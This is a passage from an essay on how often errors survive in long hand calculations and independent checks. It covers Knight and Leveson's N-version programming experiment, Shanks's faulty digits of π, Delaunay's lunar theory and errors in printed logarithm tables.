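Double entry also left more errors than independent typing mistakes would explain. If a student's two entries each had an independent 0.95% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong about once in 11,000 entries. Double entry left about one error in 3,300, roughly three times as many. Part of the excess may come from differences between students, since a careless student is more likely than average to get both entries wrong. The students also resolved the mismatches themselves, which gave them another chance to make a mistake.

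Double entry is still a large improvement on typing once, and the benefit may not depend much on who does the typing. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which describes four drug trials, cites earlier work that favors double entry whatever the clerk's skill, and whether one person types the data twice or two people type it once each. But at one error in 3,300, a job of a million entries would still have about 300 errors, so a human computer would need more repetitions or a better way to settle disagreements.

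### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Typing errors are mostly slips, and two people have no particular reason to slip in the same place. People also make mistakes because they misunderstand what to do, and two people may misunderstand it in the same way.

The best-known test of this is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It examined a method in which several programmers write the same program separately and a vote among the finished programs decides each output. Engineers had often assumed that the programs would fail independently, and some had already used two separately written programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work apart.

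Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks a set of radar points against fifteen geometrical conditions to determine whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it. They could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other.

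Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set of cases for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which had already run on several million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

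The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of such cases at 127 if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson calculated that 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, which rules out chance.

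In some pairs of programs, the failures overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case. The programmers worked on opposite sides of the country, so copying is unlikely to explain the overlap.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these were shared by two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were ordinary slips. In one program, the writer had used the wrong index for one of six coordinates, much as a clerk might copy a figure from the wrong row. The shared faults were more often misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the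 cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

Voting still made failures about 19 times rarer. By our calculation from the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while a majority of three programs failed together on about 37. If the failures had been independent, a majority would have failed on about one case, and voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

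### The criticism and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a proper development process, with stricter rules and more testing, would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

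Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, wrote that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. The critics had not checked whether their own programs failed independently. The flight-control specification was 64 pages long and told the teams which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

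Their strongest evidence was a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. The programmers used methods close to those the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the analysis. The group again found that the programs did not fail independently. A better process might still reduce shared faults, but the critics had no controlled comparison to show that it did.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and two groups have recently found similar results with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to a range of AI coding systems and accepted 48 of the programs they produced. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs used the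 circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

Majority votes among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, while the others failed on about 416 cases each, and at most 419. Voting removed nearly all the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one.

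*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

All these experiments involved turning a description into a procedure, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A human computer following a detailed rule book has less to misunderstand, so shared errors should be rarer than in Knight and Leveson's programs. Whoever writes the rule book is more likely to make this kind of error.

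It would be hard to show that shared errors are rare enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Hand computation has a similar problem. A million-step job allows one shared error per 20 million steps. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this limit, an experimenter would have to watch a team complete about 60 million steps without a shared error, and would need to know the right answer to each step from some other source. At one step per second, this would take nearly two years of continuous work.

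### Months of work

The data-entry experiments lasted 90 minutes per student, including training. At that pace, a million entries would take up to 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. People may become more accurate over that time, or they may get bored and careless, and we can't tell which from a single session.

Some evidence suggests that practice affects error rates. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, two data entry officers typed the main records separately, and the organisers reviewed the results after a year. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates took six to seven months to stabilise and differed considerably between types of form. A new clerk might therefore still be learning for most of a million-entry job. Barchard and Pace's students had never done data entry before, so their error rates are probably higher than an experienced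 clerk's.

Fatigue could instead raise the error rates. The experimenters supervised their students one at a time, and Johnson and colleagues' students worked in a quiet room. Someone working alone for months would have no supervision and perhaps no quiet. The totals from West Africa cover far more work, but they give only one figure per site, so they can't show whether accuracy fell late in the day or late in the project.

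Motivation is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The students worked for course credit, and little depended on their accuracy. A person who has chosen to spend years on a calculation has a stronger reason to be careful, but may also be less willing to look for a mistake that would mean starting again. A checker who almost never finds an error may stop looking closely, and 90 minutes of looking for planted errors would not reveal this.

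## Calculators working alone: Shanks's π and Delaunay's lunar theory

William Shanks calculated π by hand at intervals from 1850 to 1873. Other people later recalculated it, so his work gives some evidence about errors in work that lasts years rather than minutes. Shanks ran a boarding school in Houghton-le-Spring, in the north-east of England. Hayes (2014), in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*, describes him as an amateur on the margins of the mathematical community, though not a crank. He published 530 decimal places of π in January 1853, 607 later that spring, and 707 in 1873. Only the first 527 of the 707 are right, and nobody noticed the error for about seventy years.

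### How Shanks calculated π

Shanks used a formula that the English mathematician John Machin discovered in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239).

The arctangent of a number is the angle, measured in radians, whose tangent is that number. It can be worked out from an endless series:

arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

When x is 1, the series gives π/4 directly, but each further digit takes about ten times as many terms. When x is 1/5, each term is less than a twenty-fifth of the one before, so the sum converges quickly. Three terms of each series, to five decimal places, give 0.19739 for arctan(1/5) and 0.00418 for arctan(1/239). The formula then gives 3.14152, which is too small by 0.00007.

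Shanks did the same with 506 terms of the first series and about 149 of the second, all to 709 places. Hayes estimates that the positive terms of the first series alone, written as one sum, would fill a sheet of paper two metres wide and a metre high. Erwin Engert, an enthusiast, tried the method by hand with 20 and 40 digits. He had so much trouble keeping the digits aligned that he printed ruled forms for the larger calculation.

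If a calculator gets each power of 1/5 from the previous one, a blunder in one power spoils all the later ones. But a blunder in dividing a power by the odd number in its term, or in copying the result into the sum, affects only that term. It usually leaves the earlier decimal places of π correct and spoils those that follow.

### The dropped zero

The first blunder that spoiled Shanks's result was of this second kind. D. F. Ferguson, a teacher at the Royal Naval College, traced it to the term 1/(497 × 5^497), and gave the details in Smith, Wrench and Ferguson's *A New Approximation to π* (1947). These are the digits of that term from the 528th decimal place to the 547th:

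| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 00804 82897 38430 58350 |
| Shanks | 00848 28973 84305 83501 |

Shanks left out the zero in the 531st place, which moved all the later digits one place to the left. This made the term too large by about 4.3 × 10^−531. Machin's formula multiplies the term by 16, so π came out too large by about 7 units in the 530th place. The correct digits of π in places 528 to 530 are 494, and adding 7 gives 501, so the first wrong digit is the 528th.

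Shanks's published figures agree with this. Hayes reprints his value of arctan(1/5), which has 83776 17781 from the 526th place where the correct digits are 83775 74220. Adding sixteen times the difference to π again turns 494 into 501. The difference exceeds what the dropped zero can explain by one unit in the 533rd place. Smith and Wrench list this as a separate error, and Hayes finds that a 2 in the same term has become a 3.

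Shanks probably made the first mistake while copying. The digits of this term repeat every 210 places, so he could extend it from 530 places to 609 by copying earlier digits, with no new arithmetic. The zero he missed was the first digit he had to add.

*William Shanks*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, and the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shanks, William* (2008) both say that Shanks omitted two terms. He can't have omitted either term completely. Leaving out 1/(497 × 5^497) would have made his value of π go wrong at about the 349th place, and leaving out 1/(29 × 5^29), the other term that Ferguson identified, would have done so at about the 21st.

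### The other errors

According to Ferguson, Shanks made the second blunder by leaving out the digits of 1/(29 × 5^29) from the 569th place onwards. Hayes agrees that Shanks went wrong at that place, but he takes Ferguson to mean a different term, 1/(145 × 5^145), and finds that cutting it short does not reproduce Shanks's figures. He can reproduce them by dropping five digits from that term and moving the rest to the left.

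Both explanations fit, because they change the sum by the same amount. The missing digits of 1/(29 × 5^29) are 17241379…, the decimal expansion of 5/29. The digits of 1/(145 × 5^145) from the same place are those of 20/29, and dropping the first five digits leaves those of 15/29. Either way, the sum loses 5/29 of a unit in the 568th place. We can't tell from the published total which mistake Shanks made, though Ferguson's explanation is simpler.

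Smith and Wrench found two more discrepancies. Shanks's arctan(1/239) is too large by about 4.8 × 10^−592, and his arctan(1/5) has a remaining error of about 5.2 × 10^−602. Hayes looked for simple slips that would explain these and found none. He also noticed that in 1873 Shanks changed the last eight digits of his 1853 value of arctan(1/5) without saying why, and the new digits are wrong too.

Others checked part of Shanks's work. His former teacher, the mathematician William Rutherford, confirmed the first 440 places of π, and by 1854 an independent calculation had confirmed 500. The first error was only 28 places further on, but no one seems to have checked that far until the 1940s. Gould's bibliography *What Is the Value of π* simply lists Shanks's 707 places as the latest extension.

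We know little about how Shanks checked his own work. According to MacTutor, he spent his mornings calculating new digits and his afternoons checking them. If he checked them by rereading what he had copied, his method resembled the visual checking that performed so badly in Barchard and Pace's experiment.

### Ferguson's recalculation

Sources disagree about when Ferguson began. MacTutor and the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography give 1944, while the editors of the 1947 report say 1945. Time magazine, reporting on his 1946 letter to *Nature*, wrote that he had started looking into the old figures "early this year". He used a different formula,

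π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985),

and a mechanical desk calculator. When his result disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place, he rechecked his own work first, and the disagreement remained.

For each term of arctan(1/4), Ferguson followed a routine of five steps:

1. He divided the previous odd power of 1/4 by 16 to get the next one.
2. He multiplied the new power by 4,096 and compared the result with the power he had found three rounds earlier.
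3. He divided the new power by its odd number to get the term.
4. He multiplied the term by 16 times the odd number and compared the result with the previous power.
5. After copying the term for the final addition, he multiplied the copy by the odd number, which should give back the power.

Two of these steps produce new figures, and the other three check them. Checking therefore took up more than half of the routine, but it did not make the work many times longer. Multiplying back uses different figures from the original division, so repeating the same slip is unlikely to give a matching answer.

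Shanks could have caught his error with the fifth step, multiplying his copied term by 497. The product should have been 1/5^497, but with the zero missing it would have been off by two units in the 528th place.

Ferguson also checked two of his three arctangents together. The sum of arctan(1/20) and arctan(1/1985) is exactly arctan(5/99), so he calculated arctan(5/99) separately. It matched their sum to more than 710 places.

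### Smith and Wrench's remainder checks

In December 1945 the editors of *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation* suggested that John Wrench recalculate π with Machin's formula. He learned that Levi Smith, of Talbotton, Georgia, had been working on arctan(1/239) since 1940. Smith had calculated it to 820 places without using earlier calculations. Wrench took arctan(1/5), but he mostly checked and extended the terms Shanks had published, so his half was less independent than Smith's.

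Wrench based his terms on powers of 2. For example, the fourth term of the series is 1/(7 × 5^7), which equals 2^7/(7 × 10^7). Dividing 2^7, or 128, by 7 gives 18 with remainder 2, so the first seven decimals of the term are 0000018 and the rest are the decimals of 2/7, which repeat 285714.

By a theorem of Fermat, 2^p and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by a prime number p. For example, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. If someone had copied 128 as 138, the remainder would have been 5. Wrench used Euler's extension of the theorem, which also covers odd numbers that are not prime, to check every power in his table beyond 2^531.

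He still had to turn the remainders into decimals. Many of these repeating decimals have a cycle whose two halves add up to a row of nines, which gave him a way to check them. The cycle of 1/7, for instance, is 142857, and 142 + 857 = 999. He checked the remaining cases, and the addition of all the terms, by doing the machine calculation twice.

For arctan(1/239), the check every hundred decimal places was to divide by 10^10 + 1 and keep only the remainder. Remainders follow the same rules of arithmetic as the numbers they come from, so a short calculation with remainders can test a much longer one. A random mistake would pass about one time in ten billion. But the check would not catch correct arithmetic done on the wrong number.

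In January 1947 Wrench had π to 808 places, and Ferguson's 710 places agreed with it. In *A New Approximation to π (conclusion)* (1948), Ferguson and Wrench reported that Ferguson had continued to 812 places with his own formula and found errors in Wrench's work. Wrench had independently found another. The corrections changed twelve digits of Wrench's value, starting with the 723rd. Smith's value of arctan(1/239) needed no correction.

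Ferguson and Wrench did not say how the errors got past Wrench's checks. Like Shanks's errors, they began soon after the last digit that a second calculation had confirmed. This is partly to be expected, since Wrench would have corrected any earlier errors before publishing. But his many internal checks did not make up for the lack of a second method after that digit.

### Shanks's error rate

We can roughly estimate how often Shanks's errors survived. He worked with about 655 terms to 709 places. Smaller terms begin with more zeros, so on average only about half of those places needed work, or about 230,000 digits in all. Each digit took at least a division to find the power, another to find the term, and an addition. That makes about 700,000 single-digit operations.

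At least five errors survived: the dropped zero, the changed digit nearby, the blunder at the 569th place, and at least one behind each of the two unexplained discrepancies. That is about one error in 140,000 operations. Students using double entry left about one error in 3,300 entries, though an entry is not quite the same as an operation.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on what counts as a step and is based on only five errors. Counting each digit once gives an error rate of one in 46,000. Also counting every small multiplication and subtraction within the long divisions gives perhaps 2.5 million operations, and a rate of one in 500,000. Allowing for both problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 1.5 million. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than ten times too high for a 95% chance of getting a million steps right.

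The error rate also varied widely around the average. About 56% of the work went into the first 530 places, where no known calculating error survived. All five errors date from the extension to 609 places in the spring of 1853, which took about 125,000 operations. If errors had been equally likely throughout the work up to 609 places, the chance of all five falling in the extension would have been less than one in a thousand.

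Rutherford's help explains some of the difference, since comparing results with him could have exposed earlier mistakes. But it doesn't explain why Shanks also got the 441st to 530th places right, where he had gone beyond Rutherford's figures. That stretch took about as many operations as the faulty extension. Hayes suggests that Shanks may have been hurrying to get his book to subscribers, or that his eyesight was getting worse at 41. Either could make errors cluster, as the mismatches did at Dangassa.

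If two people were as accurate as Shanks and made mistakes independently, they would both get the same operation wrong about once in 20 billion operations. A second calculator could therefore have eliminated almost all of his errors, with roughly twice the total work.

### Other calculations of π

Others published wrong digits of π before Shanks. This table combines MacTutor's *A chronology of π* with Math Lair's *Chronology of Calculating π*, which gives more of the claimed figures. It also includes a manuscript that Wardhaugh rediscovered in Oxford and described in *Filling a gap in the history of π*.

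| Calculator | Year | Places claimed | Places correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1699 | 72 | 71 |
| Machin | 1706 | 100 | 100 |
| De Lagny | 1719 | 127 | 112 |
| Unknown, Philadelphia | 1721 | 154 | 152 |
| Vega | 1794 | 140 | 136 |
| Rutherford | 1824 | 208 | 152 |
| Dase | 1844 | 205 | 200 |
| Clausen | 1847 | 250 | 248 |
| Lehmann | 1853 | 261 | 261 |
| Rutherford | 1853 | 440 | 440 |
| Shanks | 1873 | 707 | 527 |

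The sources differ on some of these figures. MacTutor credits Sharp, Dase and Clausen only with the digits they got right, which makes their calculations look free of errors. Wardhaugh dates Vega's calculation to 1789 and gives it 140 places in one passage and 144 digits in another. Gould dates Rutherford's longer calculation to 1843, ten years earlier than MacTutor.

Rounding alone may explain the loss of a few final digits. But De Lagny lost 15 places, Rutherford lost 56 in 1824 and Shanks lost 180, which points to blunders. So about a quarter of these calculations contained a serious mistake that their authors missed. The others show that one person could get a hundred or more digits right, and another calculation by Rutherford was correct to 440.

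The Philadelphia calculation was especially vulnerable to error. Its unknown author used a series in which every term is a multiple of √12, and first had to work out √12 to 154 places. A mistake there would have spoiled all 314 terms. The author checked the calculation a couple of times before making a neat copy in 1759, 38 years after finishing it. Wardhaugh's article has a 4 instead of a 9 in the 42nd place of the result, but he describes the value as correct to the 152nd place, so this is presumably another copying mistake, either his or the original author's.

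People still occasionally calculate π by hand. In 2022 the mathematician and YouTuber Matt Parker organised an attempt in Houghton-le-Spring using Shanks's formula. *Approximating π* (mscroggs, 2022) describes the author's two days there helping to calculate the first 100 places. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *A Slice of π* describes a larger attempt in 2024, in which Parker had more than 400 volunteers and hoped to beat Shanks's record.

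For the second attempt, Parker chose a formula with seven arctangents so that more people could work at the same time. Even the slowest of its series gains almost seven decimal places with each term, whereas the series for arctan(1/5) gains about 1.4. But the volunteers had to divide by much larger numbers, the smallest being 2,852², or 8,133,904.

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's article prints this formula as equal to π, but it adds up to 0.7854, which is π/4. The mistake is probably only in the article. If the volunteers had worked from that line, their results would all have contained the same error.

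### Delaunay's lunar theory

The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about twenty years on a calculation that was harder to check. He wanted formulas for the Moon's position at any time under the pull of both the Earth and the Sun. He published them in two volumes, in 1860 and 1867.

Delaunay worked with symbols rather than decimals. His formulas are long sums of sines and cosines, with coefficients made up of exact fractions multiplied by powers of small quantities, such as the eccentricity of the Moon's orbit. The order of a term is roughly the sum of the exponents of those quantities, and terms of higher order are usually smaller. He simplified the problem by changing variables repeatedly, then substituted the results into the formulas for the Moon's position. An early mistake could therefore spread much further than one wrong term in Shanks's sum.

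About a century later, three researchers at Boeing solved the same problem by computer, using a different method. They needed to check their program, and decided to compare its output with Delaunay's formulas term by term. Deprit, Henrard and Rom (1971), in *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, reported these corrections to his work:

| Quantity | Sine terms | Sine terms with an error | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
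| Longitude | 460 | 38 | 49 |
| Latitude | 423 | 35 | 45 |
| Motion of the perigee (the orbit's nearest point to the Earth) | – | – | 4 |
| Motion of the node (where the orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit) | – | – | 3 |

Deprit and colleagues found no errors in Delaunay's formula for the Moon's parallax, which gives its distance. The corrections total 101, which they considered very few. About 8% of the sine terms in the longitude and latitude contained an error, but each sine term can include many fractions, so the proportion of wrong fractions is lower. Some of the fractions involved very large numbers. In one coefficient for the perigee, Delaunay had a numerator of 32,145,882,707,741 where the computer gave 29,726,828,924,189.

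These figures cover the longitude and latitude only up to the seventh order, and the parallax up to the fifth. Delaunay had also added selected terms of the eighth and ninth orders to the longitude. The astronomer Henri Andoyer wrote in 1901 that most of these were wrong, and Deprit and colleagues agreed after spot-checking some. Delaunay had estimated some of the higher-order contributions by extrapolating from lower ones, so carelessness may not be the main reason for the errors. He also left out some seventh-order terms because he had carried two of his starting series only to the sixth order, an omission that rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed.

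Several of the mistakes may have had a single cause. Deprit and colleagues found a faulty addition in an expression that Delaunay used for the motions of both the perigee and the node. They thought it might explain errors of the fifth and seventh orders in both motions. One of these errors is a numerator of 23 instead of 33 in the motion of the node.

The mathematician Arthur Cayley independently repeated part of this work during Delaunay's lifetime, taking Delaunay's results and carrying out the final substitutions for the perigee and the node. Cayley reported in *On the Expression of M. Delaunay's h + g* that Delaunay wrote to him in December 1871, saying he had found identical expressions among his own papers, except for one typographical error in Cayley's version. Their agreement was good evidence that both had done the substitutions correctly. But the faulty addition came earlier, so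 Cayley had started from the same wrong expression.

The astronomer Ernest Brown found two of the errors in the node in 1897, after calculating the Moon's motion by another method. He corrected the first properly. For the second, he proposed changing Delaunay's numerator from 73,423 to 73,413, but according to Deprit and colleagues it should be 72,873.

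## Errors in printed mathematical tables

Thousands of people used printed mathematical tables, and some of them reported the mistakes they found, whereas hardly anyone had a reason to recheck Shanks's last hundred digits. Publishers collected the reports in lists of errata, which give a rough survey of the errors missed by the people who calculated and proofread the tables.

People relied most on tables of logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 2 is 0.30103 and that of 3 is 0.47712. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Here the sum is 0.77815, which the table lists as the logarithm of 6. With seven-digit numbers, this replaces a long multiplication with one addition and three look-ups. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Mathematical Table* (1911) points out that the labour of making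 a table doesn't matter to its users, "for, once made, it is made for ever". Errors in a table also remain until someone finds them.

Henry Briggs published logarithms of the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000 in 1624, and Adriaan Vlacq filled the gap in 1628. *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) traces all logarithm tables published over most of the next 300 years, directly or indirectly, to these two. Later table makers corrected and shortened them but did not recalculate the logarithms.

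### Where the errors came from

Errors could enter printed tables during calculation, rounding of the last figure, copying or typesetting. *The Calculating Engine* (Edinburgh Review, 1834) gives many examples. Dionysius Lardner, the popular lecturer who wrote it, was promoting a machine that the mathematician Charles Babbage had designed to calculate and print tables.

Lardner examined nineteen errors that a comparison with an independent French manuscript had revealed in Michael Taylor's logarithms of sines and tangents (1792). He attributed eighteen to mistakes in carrying. Those eighteen errors came from about eleven separate slips. One forgotten carry made six sines in a row wrong, and one unnecessary carry affected two. The tangent and cotangent of another angle were wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, so one was probably calculated from the other.

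After the calculation, someone had to copy the results neatly for the printer. *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943), a collection of corrections to published tables, lists a likely copying error in Earle Buckingham's *Manual of Gear Design* (1935), which has the figures 227227 instead of 227224.

Printers set tables in loose metal type, and the inking tools sometimes pulled pieces out. In Vlacq's table, a 4 and an 8 on neighbouring lines fell out, and the printer put each back in the other's place. The one error in Taylor's list that did not come from carrying was an upside-down 9. Printing could cause more errors than arithmetic. A later table maker found 38 errors in Ladislaus Chernac's 1811 table of the factors of numbers up to 1,020,000. Nine were Chernac's own, and slipping type caused the other 29.

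Rounding errors in the last figure are usually tiny, but they can be very common in tables whose makers saved work by not calculating extra digits.

### How many errors there were

Lardner picked forty volumes at random from a private collection of 140 and counted more than 3,700 errors that their publishers had acknowledged, or over 90 per volume. He didn't say how many entries the volumes contained, but he put the whole collection at over 16,000 square feet of printed figures. If the sample was typical, there was about one acknowledged error for every 1.2 square feet. That would be roughly one in 2,000 entries if the tables were printed as densely as Babbage's own logarithm table, but many had fewer entries per square foot.

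Other counts are harder to convert. *Computer Error* (X, 1997) quotes the mathematician Charles Hutton as having "a list of several thousand errors" that he had corrected in editions of Gardiner's tables. Someone who recalculated a single page of Hutton's own multiplication table found about forty errors. In 1943 *Mathematical Tables—Errata* reported at least 53 last-figure errors on one page of a table in George Snedecor's statistics textbook, and suggested that the table's four pages might contain 200.

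For some tables, the number of entries is known or easy to work out:

| Table | Entries | Errors found or estimated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's logarithms of sines and tangents | 648,000 | 19 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Factor tables for the first nine million numbers | 2,400,000 | 141 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Chernac's factor table | 272,000 | 38 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Babbage's logarithms above 100,000 | 8,000 | 452, nearly all in the last figure | 1 in 18 |
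| Vega's logarithms of sines and tangents | 90,720 | about 43,000, in the last figure | 1 in 2 |

The error count for the nine million numbers is probably the most complete, because D. N. Lehmer made a new factor table in 1909 and confirmed the existing list of 141 errors. These tables were about five times as accurate as the students' double entry in Barchard and Pace's experiment, and finding each factor took more work than typing a figure.

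Georg Vega's *Thesaurus Logarithmorum Completus* (1794) gave logarithms to ten places. Carl Friedrich Gauss compared samples of the trigonometric part with more accurate values and estimated that it contained between 31,983 and 47,746 errors in the last figure. Max von Leber later checked the entries for 1,060 angles and estimated that there were about 43,000 errors, about 93% of which were off by a single unit. An error of one unit in the tenth place would change a distance of 1,000 kilometres by about a quarter of a millimetre.

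The logarithm of an angle's sine equals the logarithm of its cosine plus that of its tangent. Wolfram's *Gauss on Vega's Thesaurus Logarithmorum Completus* reports that Gauss noticed the printed figures in Vega's table always agreed with this rule. But when all three values are rounded correctly, the last figures fail to add up about a quarter of the time. The perfect agreement suggests that one column in Vega's source, mostly an earlier table by Vlacq, was worked out from the rounded figures in the other two. A user who checked the columns against each other would have found nothing wrong.

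Hafner (2014) adds that Vega offered a gold ducat to the first person to report each error. Paying for every error in Gauss's higher estimate would have cost Vega about 167 kilograms of gold. In Vega's lifetime, only 138 errors were on a published list, about one in 300 of the number von Leber estimated.

Vega's case is extreme because few people would notice a wrong tenth decimal. But every list of errors depends on how hard people have looked, and a long one may only mean that many careful people used the table. The lists also leave out mistakes that proofreaders caught, so we can't use them to work out how often the calculators made mistakes. Some printing errors may not be in every copy of a book, since type could fall out partway through a print run.

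The corrections could be wrong too. The *Nautical Almanac*, the British government's annual book of astronomical predictions for sailors, published the list of Taylor's errors in its volume for 1832. One item gave the angle as 4°18′3″. The volume for 1833 changed this to 14°18′2″, which was also wrong, and Lardner proposed 14°18′3″ instead. Anyone who looked up either wrong angle would not have found the faulty figures there, so they would probably have been confused rather than misled.

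### Errors copied from book to book

Babbage published his own seven-place logarithm table in 1827 for the survey of Ireland. While checking the proofs against older tables, he noticed that some errors appeared in several of them. Roegel (2012), in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*, reprints his report. Babbage found six errors that were common to almost all the tables he examined, and traced them to Vlacq's book of 1628. The last two columns below show the sixth and seventh decimals after rounding:

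| Number | Vlacq's 6th to 10th decimals | Correct decimals | Rounded from Vlacq | Rounded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 39751 | 38751 | 40 | 39 |
| 38,962 | 13420 | 12420 | 13 | 12 |
| 57,628 | 35875 | 35475 | 36 | 35 |
| 57,629 | 10436 | 10836 | 10 | 11 |
| 63,747 | 97412 | 97512 | 97 | 98 |
| 67,951 | 58424 | 58524 | 58 | 59 |

In the last four cases, Vlacq's mistake is in the eighth decimal, which a seven-place table leaves out. The mistake still makes the seventh decimal wrong, because it causes the table maker to round the wrong way.

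Babbage also looked at a Chinese table in the Royal Society's library with no sign of a European source. It had the same six errors, and he concluded that its makers had copied Vlacq. This seems right, since people working separately would hardly make the same six mistakes.

Lardner wrote that thirteen sets of tables published in London shared all six errors. Babbage's list shows that at least four of the thirteen, Taylor's and three editions of Hutton's, had the first two logarithms right and the other four wrong. Their editors had corrected some of Vlacq's errors and copied the rest.

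Two books that gave the same logarithm were therefore weak evidence that it was right, because both might have copied it from the same source. A dozen tables that all came from Vlacq were no better evidence than one, just as clerks who all add up the same misprinted column can agree on a wrong total.

Checking proofs against uncorrected tables could put errors back. The first readers of Babbage's proofs used corrected tables and had the right logarithm for 24,626. Different readers then used uncorrected tables and changed it to the wrong one. Readers caught the mistake in two later readings, but by then the printer had cast the pages as solid metal plates, so Babbage had to include it in his errata. An account of the meeting where Babbage presented his findings includes a list of the correct logarithms, but in Roegel's reprint the value for 24,626 ends in 40, which repeats Vlacq's error.

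Babbage's readers checked the proofs nine times but still missed another of Vlacq's misprints, in the logarithm of 52,943. Sang, in *Mr Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, reports that it was still in the 1841 edition of Babbage's table. The tables of Taylor, Hutton and Jean-François Callet, which the readers had used, all had the same error. Vega's table of the logarithms of numbers stopped at 100,000, so the readers could not use it to check the logarithms of larger numbers. Babbage had taken his figures from Callet's table, and Callet was careless about rounding, so most of the 450 last-figure errors above 100,000 were probably Callet's.

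Separate calculation was a better check, but it could fail too. Two people independently calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for an Astronomical Society catalogue and got the same wrong answer. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position. He got the same wrong answer at first and found the error only on his second attempt.

### Whether bad tables wrecked ships

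People often say that errors in tables caused shipwrecks. VanderLeest writes in *Human Computers* that by the 1800s ships were running aground because of them, but gives no example. Lardner's long survey of faulty tables doesn't mention a wreck either, though he had every reason to include one if he knew of one.

Baily found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables that the *Nautical Almanac*'s calculators had used for many years, and someone else found over a thousand in the first edition of the tables that sailors used with it. The worst of Taylor's nineteen errors would shift an angle by about 19 seconds of arc, which would put a ship's latitude out by a third of a nautical mile. But sailors could also find their longitude from the angle between the Moon and a star, and this method magnifies errors about thirty times, because the Moon takes a month to circle the sky while the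 Earth turns once a day. The same error could put a ship's longitude out by about nine nautical miles, which could be dangerous near a coast at night.

Most errors were much smaller. The astronomer Charles Smiley and his colleagues recalculated a 1942 American navigation table and found 2,892 errors. All but 203 were off by a single unit in the last figure. Smiley estimated that the worst error could put a ship 4.4 nautical miles out of position, but thought this was unlikely in ordinary navigation.

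It would also be hard to show that a table had caused a particular wreck. The economic historians Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar write that about 5% of British ships leaving in summer for the United States in the 1780s never returned. A ship that disappeared usually took its navigator's calculations with it, and storms and bad charts could also cause wrecks.

Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, doubts that errors in tables were as serious a problem as Lardner claimed. Lardner's article grew out of a lecture tour on Babbage's machines, in which he played up the scandal of faulty tables because the institutes hosting him thought the mathematics too hard for their audiences. Swade also objects that Lardner ignored how users corrected tables over decades and sometimes centuries. Experts in England, Sweden and France, including the astronomer George Airy, rejected the machines as a way to make tables.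 Misprints may have caused some shipwrecks, but the usual claim about such losses goes well beyond the evidence.

### Wrong entries and wrong steps

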